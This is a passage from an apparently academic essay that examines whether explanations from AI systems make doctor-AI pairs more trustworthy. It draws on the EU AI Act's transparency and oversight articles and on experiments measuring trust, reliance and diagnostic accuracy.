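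A more basic difficulty is that explanations are a useful proxy for reliability only if we know that dyads with explanations are more reliable. To know that, we need data on the reliability of dyads, which the proxy was supposed to replace. Until we have that data, a patient who learns that her hospital's AI offers explanations has at most a weak reason for trust, because her doctor may never open them or may use them badly.

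The causal part of the argument is stronger. If explanations help doctors correct errors, they make the dyad more reliable whether or not anyone has measured it. Debugging, where Ferrario and Loi called the contribution of explanations "indirect", is finished before the doctor uses the AI. But the dermatologist consults explanations while making a diagnosis, so they are part of the process the patient is trusting, even if test results would give her better evidence that the process works.

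### Trustworthy AI and the EU's oversight rules

The idea of a dyad is also relevant to the wider debate about "trustworthy AI", a phrase the European Union made prominent with its 2019 ethics guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the expert group behind them, objected that only humans can be trustworthy. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2025), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, quote his objection and answer that trustworthiness belongs to a network of people and technology, not to the artefact alone. A dyad is a very small network of this kind. Because it includes a doctor, who has motives and can bear responsibility, it avoids part of Hatherley's objection to trust in machines. But if Alvarado is right, the doctor may end up responsible for errors she had no real chance of catching.

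Caltagirone and colleagues would extend trust to everyone who creates the AI or produces the information it uses. Ferrario and Loi acknowledge that the public may also have to trust the companies that make AI, but do not examine those relationships.

Some duties in the EU's AI Act resemble the argument for dyads. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their outputs and use them appropriately. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the instructions must state the level of accuracy users can expect, but must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable". The Article thus seems to allow high-risk systems that do not explain individual outputs, provided deployers can interpret those outputs in some other way.

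The oversight required by Article 14 is closer to the careful physician's. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' limitations, monitor their operation, interpret their outputs and override them. These people must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on an AI's output, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes as overtrust. Under Article 14, then, users should not trust the AI completely, much as the paradox requires.

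However, neither Article requires anyone to measure whether human oversight makes the results more accurate. A doctor who can override an AI can correct its errors, but can also replace a correct output with a wrong one. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 goes further and requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in areas such as policing and border control.

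These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and credit assessment. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, they apply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so the later date applies to much diagnostic AI. The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk AI had appeared by then. The 2026 Regulation may also lead to narrower duties for medical AI, because it allows the Commission to limit specific requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection.

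### Auditing doctors together with their AI

Ferrario and Loi recognise that public trust in a dyad could be justified without being warranted. For instance, a hospital's reputation might lead patients to keep trusting its doctors after the doctors had become worse at using AI. Ferrario and Loi suggest that new institutions could audit dyads on behalf of different publics. For the calculation above, auditors could give doctors cases with known answers and record how often they corrected the AI and how often they wrongly overruled it, with and without explanations.

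But Ferrario and Loi also ask whether such institutions are compatible with high public trust. They say that control expresses a lack of trust, and they cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who warned in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that trying to rebuild public trust through ever tighter institutional control could endanger it.

Whether auditing doctors raises public trust in them depends on who counts as the public. A patient who knows that competent auditors have tested her doctor may justifiably check less herself, so her trust rises. But a society that pays for permanent inspections is monitoring its doctors more, so by the same measure its trust falls. Auditing doctors before they start using an AI would avoid some of this loss, because Ferrario and Loi's model counts only checks made after the decision to rely on something. But doctors' habits change and suppliers update their software,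 so one audit would not be enough for long.

Patients would also have to trust the auditors. The radiologists interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* wanted an independent body to assess AI before they used it, but feared that this body might be corrupt.

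## What experiments show about explanations, trust and accuracy

To test Ferrario and Loi's account of trust in an AI, researchers would have to find out whether explanations lead users to believe that a good AI is trustworthy and a bad one is not. They would also have to find out whether users then feel less need to check the good one. To test the account of public trust, researchers would have to find out whether explanations make a doctor and an AI more accurate together. The most common experiments simply ask people how much they trust a system.

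### Ratings of trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Atf and Lewis call this "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in their results. "Weak" is the better word, since a correlation of that size accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. About 78 per cent of the variation between the studies' results reflected real differences rather than sampling error. The reported spread implies that the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4.

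A correlation between how people rate a system's explanations and how much they say they trust it doesn't show that the explanations cause trust. People who already trust the system may rate its explanations more highly.

In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) assigned people to different kinds of explanation, or none, in a simulated loan-approval game. On a five-point scale, mean trust was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with a list of the important factors, 3.87 with more detailed explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones that participants could query. But only 15 people took part, or about four per group, so one person answering 5 instead of 3 would raise a group's mean by about half a point.

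Sunny's design could have tested whether explanations produce warranted trust, because every participant used both a good AI, which was right about 90 per cent of the time, and a bad one, which was right about 65 per cent of the time. If explanations did produce warranted trust, participants' ratings of the two should have been further apart when explanations were given. Sunny doesn't report separate ratings, but remarks that participants accepted the bad AI more readily when they could follow or challenge its reasoning. If a larger study confirmed this, it would count against the idea that explanations build warranted trust, because the explanations would be raising trust in an AI that did not deserve it.

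Higher trust ratings alone are weak evidence that explanations help users judge a system. If an explanation raised everyone's trust in every system by one point, it would look like a success in most questionnaires, even though users would be no better at telling a good system from a bad one. Ratings also do not show whether a user's belief is justified, because they do not record the reasons for it. Two participants might give the same rating, one because the explanations matched what she knows about lending and the other simply because he liked being given reasons.

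### What people say and what they do

Some researchers use "trust" to mean an answer on a questionnaire, and others use it to mean a kind of behaviour. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, illustrate the confusion with two experiments from 2019. Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones and measured trust by how often they followed the machine's prediction. People followed it more often when they saw explanations. Cheng and colleagues showed people how an algorithm made decisions about university admissions and measured trust with a survey scale. Their participants understood the algorithm better but did not trust it more. The two results need not conflict, because the experiments measured different things, and Scharowski and colleagues would call Lai and Tan's measure reliance.

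People's reported trust in an AI can be higher or lower than their behaviour suggests. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychology of trust, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) cite research in which people report trusting an AI but do not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural study whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements about equally in response to advice from either.

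Counting how often people follow advice still does not measure monitoring, because a person may follow an answer with or without checking it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring monitoring. Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, along with answers from a fictional language model called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it included links to sources. They also asked participants whether they would be likely to ask Theta a follow-up question.

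When Theta gave a correct answer with neither explanation nor links, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question in 71 per cent of cases. With an explanation, this fell to 28 per cent. For incorrect answers, it fell from 65 per cent to 28 per cent. Explanations reduced the wish to ask more by a similar amount whether or not Theta was right, which would be unexpected if the answer's quality were causing the change. However, a follow-up question is an imperfect sign of monitoring. Someone who has been told only "yes" may want to ask why, and an explanation removes the need to. Participants with explanations also spent no less time on the task.

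Links to sources worked better. Without an explanation, links raised participants' agreement with correct answers from 67 to 73 per cent and lowered their agreement with incorrect ones from 78 to 68 per cent, although participants clicked on the links in fewer than three cases in ten. This fits Ferrario and Loi's view that justification usually comes from evidence other than explanations, since a link lets the user check the answer against something the model did not write.

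### Following wrong advice

Experiments in which the AI is sometimes wrong can show whether explanations help people decide when to follow its advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, none of them car dealers, to judge whether used cars were overpriced. They received advice from the language model GPT-5.1 on listings chosen so that it was right 75 per cent of the time. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people logic questions from the American law-school admission test, with advice from ChatGPT-5 that was right 60 per cent of the time. The table shows how often people answered correctly without explanations and with explanations written by a language model.

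| | Right answers when the AI was right | Right answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Factual questions** (Kim and colleagues, no links) | 67.2% → 78.2% | 21.8% → 17.2% |
| **Used-car prices** (Mishra and colleagues) | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| **Law-school test** (Cohen and colleagues) | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

For factual questions and car prices, explanations mainly made people agree with the AI more. People corrected slightly fewer errors on car prices, which could easily be chance, but there was no sign of an improvement. Participants still became about three percentage points more accurate overall, because the AI they agreed with more often was usually right.

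The car buyers would have done better to follow the AI every time. Their average accuracy was about 62 per cent without explanations and 65 per cent with them, against 75 per cent for the AI alone. Without explanations, they corrected 40 per cent of the AI's errors but wrongly overruled 30 per cent of its correct outputs, a ratio of about 1.3. Explanations raised the ratio to about 1.5, but by the calculation in the previous section, a person working with an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time needs a ratio above 3 to improve on it.

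Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the car's specifications. People followed the AI more often when the two verdicts agreed, even though the researchers had selected the listings so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Participants had no way of knowing this, and outside the laboratory agreement between two sources is often good evidence.

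The law-school result is the best evidence in the table that explanations help. People who saw them agreed more often with correct advice and corrected more of the AI's errors. Their overall accuracy was 72.5 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the AI. Explanations written by human experts helped much less. However, each group had only 20 people, and even the best group failed to correct more than half of the errors.

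Cohen and colleagues got different results with visual puzzles in which people had to infer a missing panel. In an experiment with 27 people, accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent when participants saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 49 per cent. In a larger experiment with 100 people, those who saw explanations from a language model recovered from 16 per cent of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group that had AI support, though the differences between these groups may have been due to chance.

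One likely reason for the contrast is that a logic question contains everything needed to check the explanation. The reader can compare each step with the original argument, but a verbal account of a picture puzzle is harder to compare with the picture. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that whether people can verify a claim themselves predicts reliance better than whether they are given an explanation. If so, a doctor will benefit from an explanation mainly when she could have checked the same point herself.

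These explanations also differ from the ones Ferrario and Loi had in mind. Kim and colleagues point out that a language model's explanation gives reasons to think its answer is correct, but doesn't necessarily describe how the model arrived at it. A persuasive argument for a wrong answer may mislead people more than a map of highlighted pixels.

People can learn how accurate an AI is without explanations if they find out whether its advice was right. In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who saw the correct answer after each round adjusted their reliance to a language model's accuracy within a small number of rounds. The paper notes that such quick feedback may be rare in practice. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right. Any study of how trust develops over time, such as the one Ferrario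 proposed in 2025, would therefore need to separate what doctors learn from explanations from what they learn from outcomes.

### Doctors and AI together

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested clinicians on a problem much like that of Ferrario and Loi's dermatologist. According to The Hospitalist, hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and had to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. All of them received an AI's predictions, and 226 clinicians also received explanations, while 231 did not.

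According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw an ordinary AI's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI, and explanations did not prevent this drop even though they revealed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

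The clinicians had the same kind of clue as the dermatologist in Ferrario and Loi's example, who overruled his AI when it relied on pixels far from the lesion. On the whole they did not benefit from it. Others still might, since an experienced specialist reading familiar images may notice more than a hospital generalist, and a survey lacks the consequences of a real diagnosis. But the example depends on a skill that many clinicians seem to lack.

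Specialists may gain little from explanations even when the AI is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. The experiment was one of only eight studies in the review, about 16 per cent, rated as having a low risk of bias.

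A positive result can also come from a study that doesn't test explanations when the AI is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations improved accuracy, but it used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made clinicians agree with the AI would have made them more accurate.

The most encouraging medical result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In their experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases with images. Some worked without AI. The others had help from GPT-4, already an old model by then, which gave them either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step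 reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians to find and correct the AI's errors, but their figures on errors support this only weakly. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed it in 30 per cent of cases. Those who saw little or no explanation followed it in 25 to 31 per cent, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. Radiologists who saw the ranked list followed a wrong first choice much more often, in 63 to 80 per cent of cases. These comparisons are rough because GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes in every format.

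Some of the improvement probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it gave a plain diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues analysed only the cases where its diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. However, this excluded many of the cases where the format could have mattered most, and the benefit remained in a separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness. The experiment therefore supports giving radiologists this kind of output, but it doesn't settle whether the explanation helped them judge the AI's advice.

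Mishra and colleagues report that Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that, across 106 experiments, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Explanations could still improve such partnerships, so a different meta-analysis that Mishra and colleagues cite is stronger evidence against Ferrario and Loi's account. It found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further.

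### Trust among the public

Ferrario and Loi's positive argument concerns patients, who will rarely see an explanation of an AI's output but may learn that somebody competent has inspected the AI or is supervising it. In *Social Explainability of AI*, Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues call this information a "social" explanation. They compare it with boarding a plane, where most passengers know little about how the aircraft works but trust the institutions that regulate it.

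In one experiment, 350 British adults received explanations of why an AI had chosen certain online advertisements. The technical explanations listed the factors behind the choice with percentage weights. The social ones included either a mention of certification by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, or a promise to respect the user's privacy. Some explanations combined a social statement with a simple reason, such as an earlier search for carpentry tools. Participants rated their confidence in the system and how much they liked using it for decisions.

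The effect depended on how good participants thought they were with digital technology. Technical explanations raised trust among those who called their skills excellent and lowered it among those who called them satisfactory. For the less skilled group, social explanations produced more trust than technical ones. Overall, combined explanations produced more trust than purely social ones. An earlier project in Vienna, described by Atf and Lewis, also suggests that the institution behind a tool matters. Residents who used a tool for tracking their carbon footprint cared less about how it made its calculations than about whether researchers or a for-profit company had built it.

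However, participants in the British experiment could not check whether the regulator had certified anything, so a false statement would presumably have won as much trust as a true one. Kroeger and colleagues acknowledge that winning trust does not make a system trustworthy. Advertisements also involve much smaller risks than a cancer diagnosis, and participants rated the AI rather than a professional using it. To test Ferrario and Loi's claim directly, researchers would have to tell patients truthfully how accurate particular doctors are with their AI, then see whether patients place more trust in the more accurate pairs.

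### The trouble with measuring trust

Ferrario later co-wrote *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023), a review of 1,156 articles. It found the field still largely exploratory. The most cited article introduced LIME, a popular method for explaining individual predictions. The LIME researchers asked participants questions such as whether they would trust a given prediction, but did not define trust. More than 13 per cent of the articles cite a questionnaire from 2000 on trust in automated systems, which its developers had not validated. About 80 per cent of the articles came from Western, industrialised and wealthy countries, so even a consistent result might not hold elsewhere.

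In an earlier paper that Ferrario also co-wrote, *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI* (2022), Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues question what a trust score means. If one group averages 5 on a seven-point scale and another averages 6, it is unclear how much more the second group trusts the AI or what a designer should do about it. A score would have a clearer meaning if it came from a model that calculates trust from the stakes and how much a person plans to monitor the AI, like the one Ferrario and Loi developed with Viganò. But in 2022, Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues knew of no experiment on people using AI that had applied such a model.

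A single score may also fail to identify the kind of user that Ferrario and Loi value most. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) survey how studies evaluate trust and argue that researchers have neglected distrust. They draw on psychological work that treats trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so a person can be high in both, pursuing the benefits of a relationship while watching for its risks. The careful physician fits this description, but might score 4 out of 7 on an ordinary trust scale, the same as a colleague who has never used the system and has no opinion.
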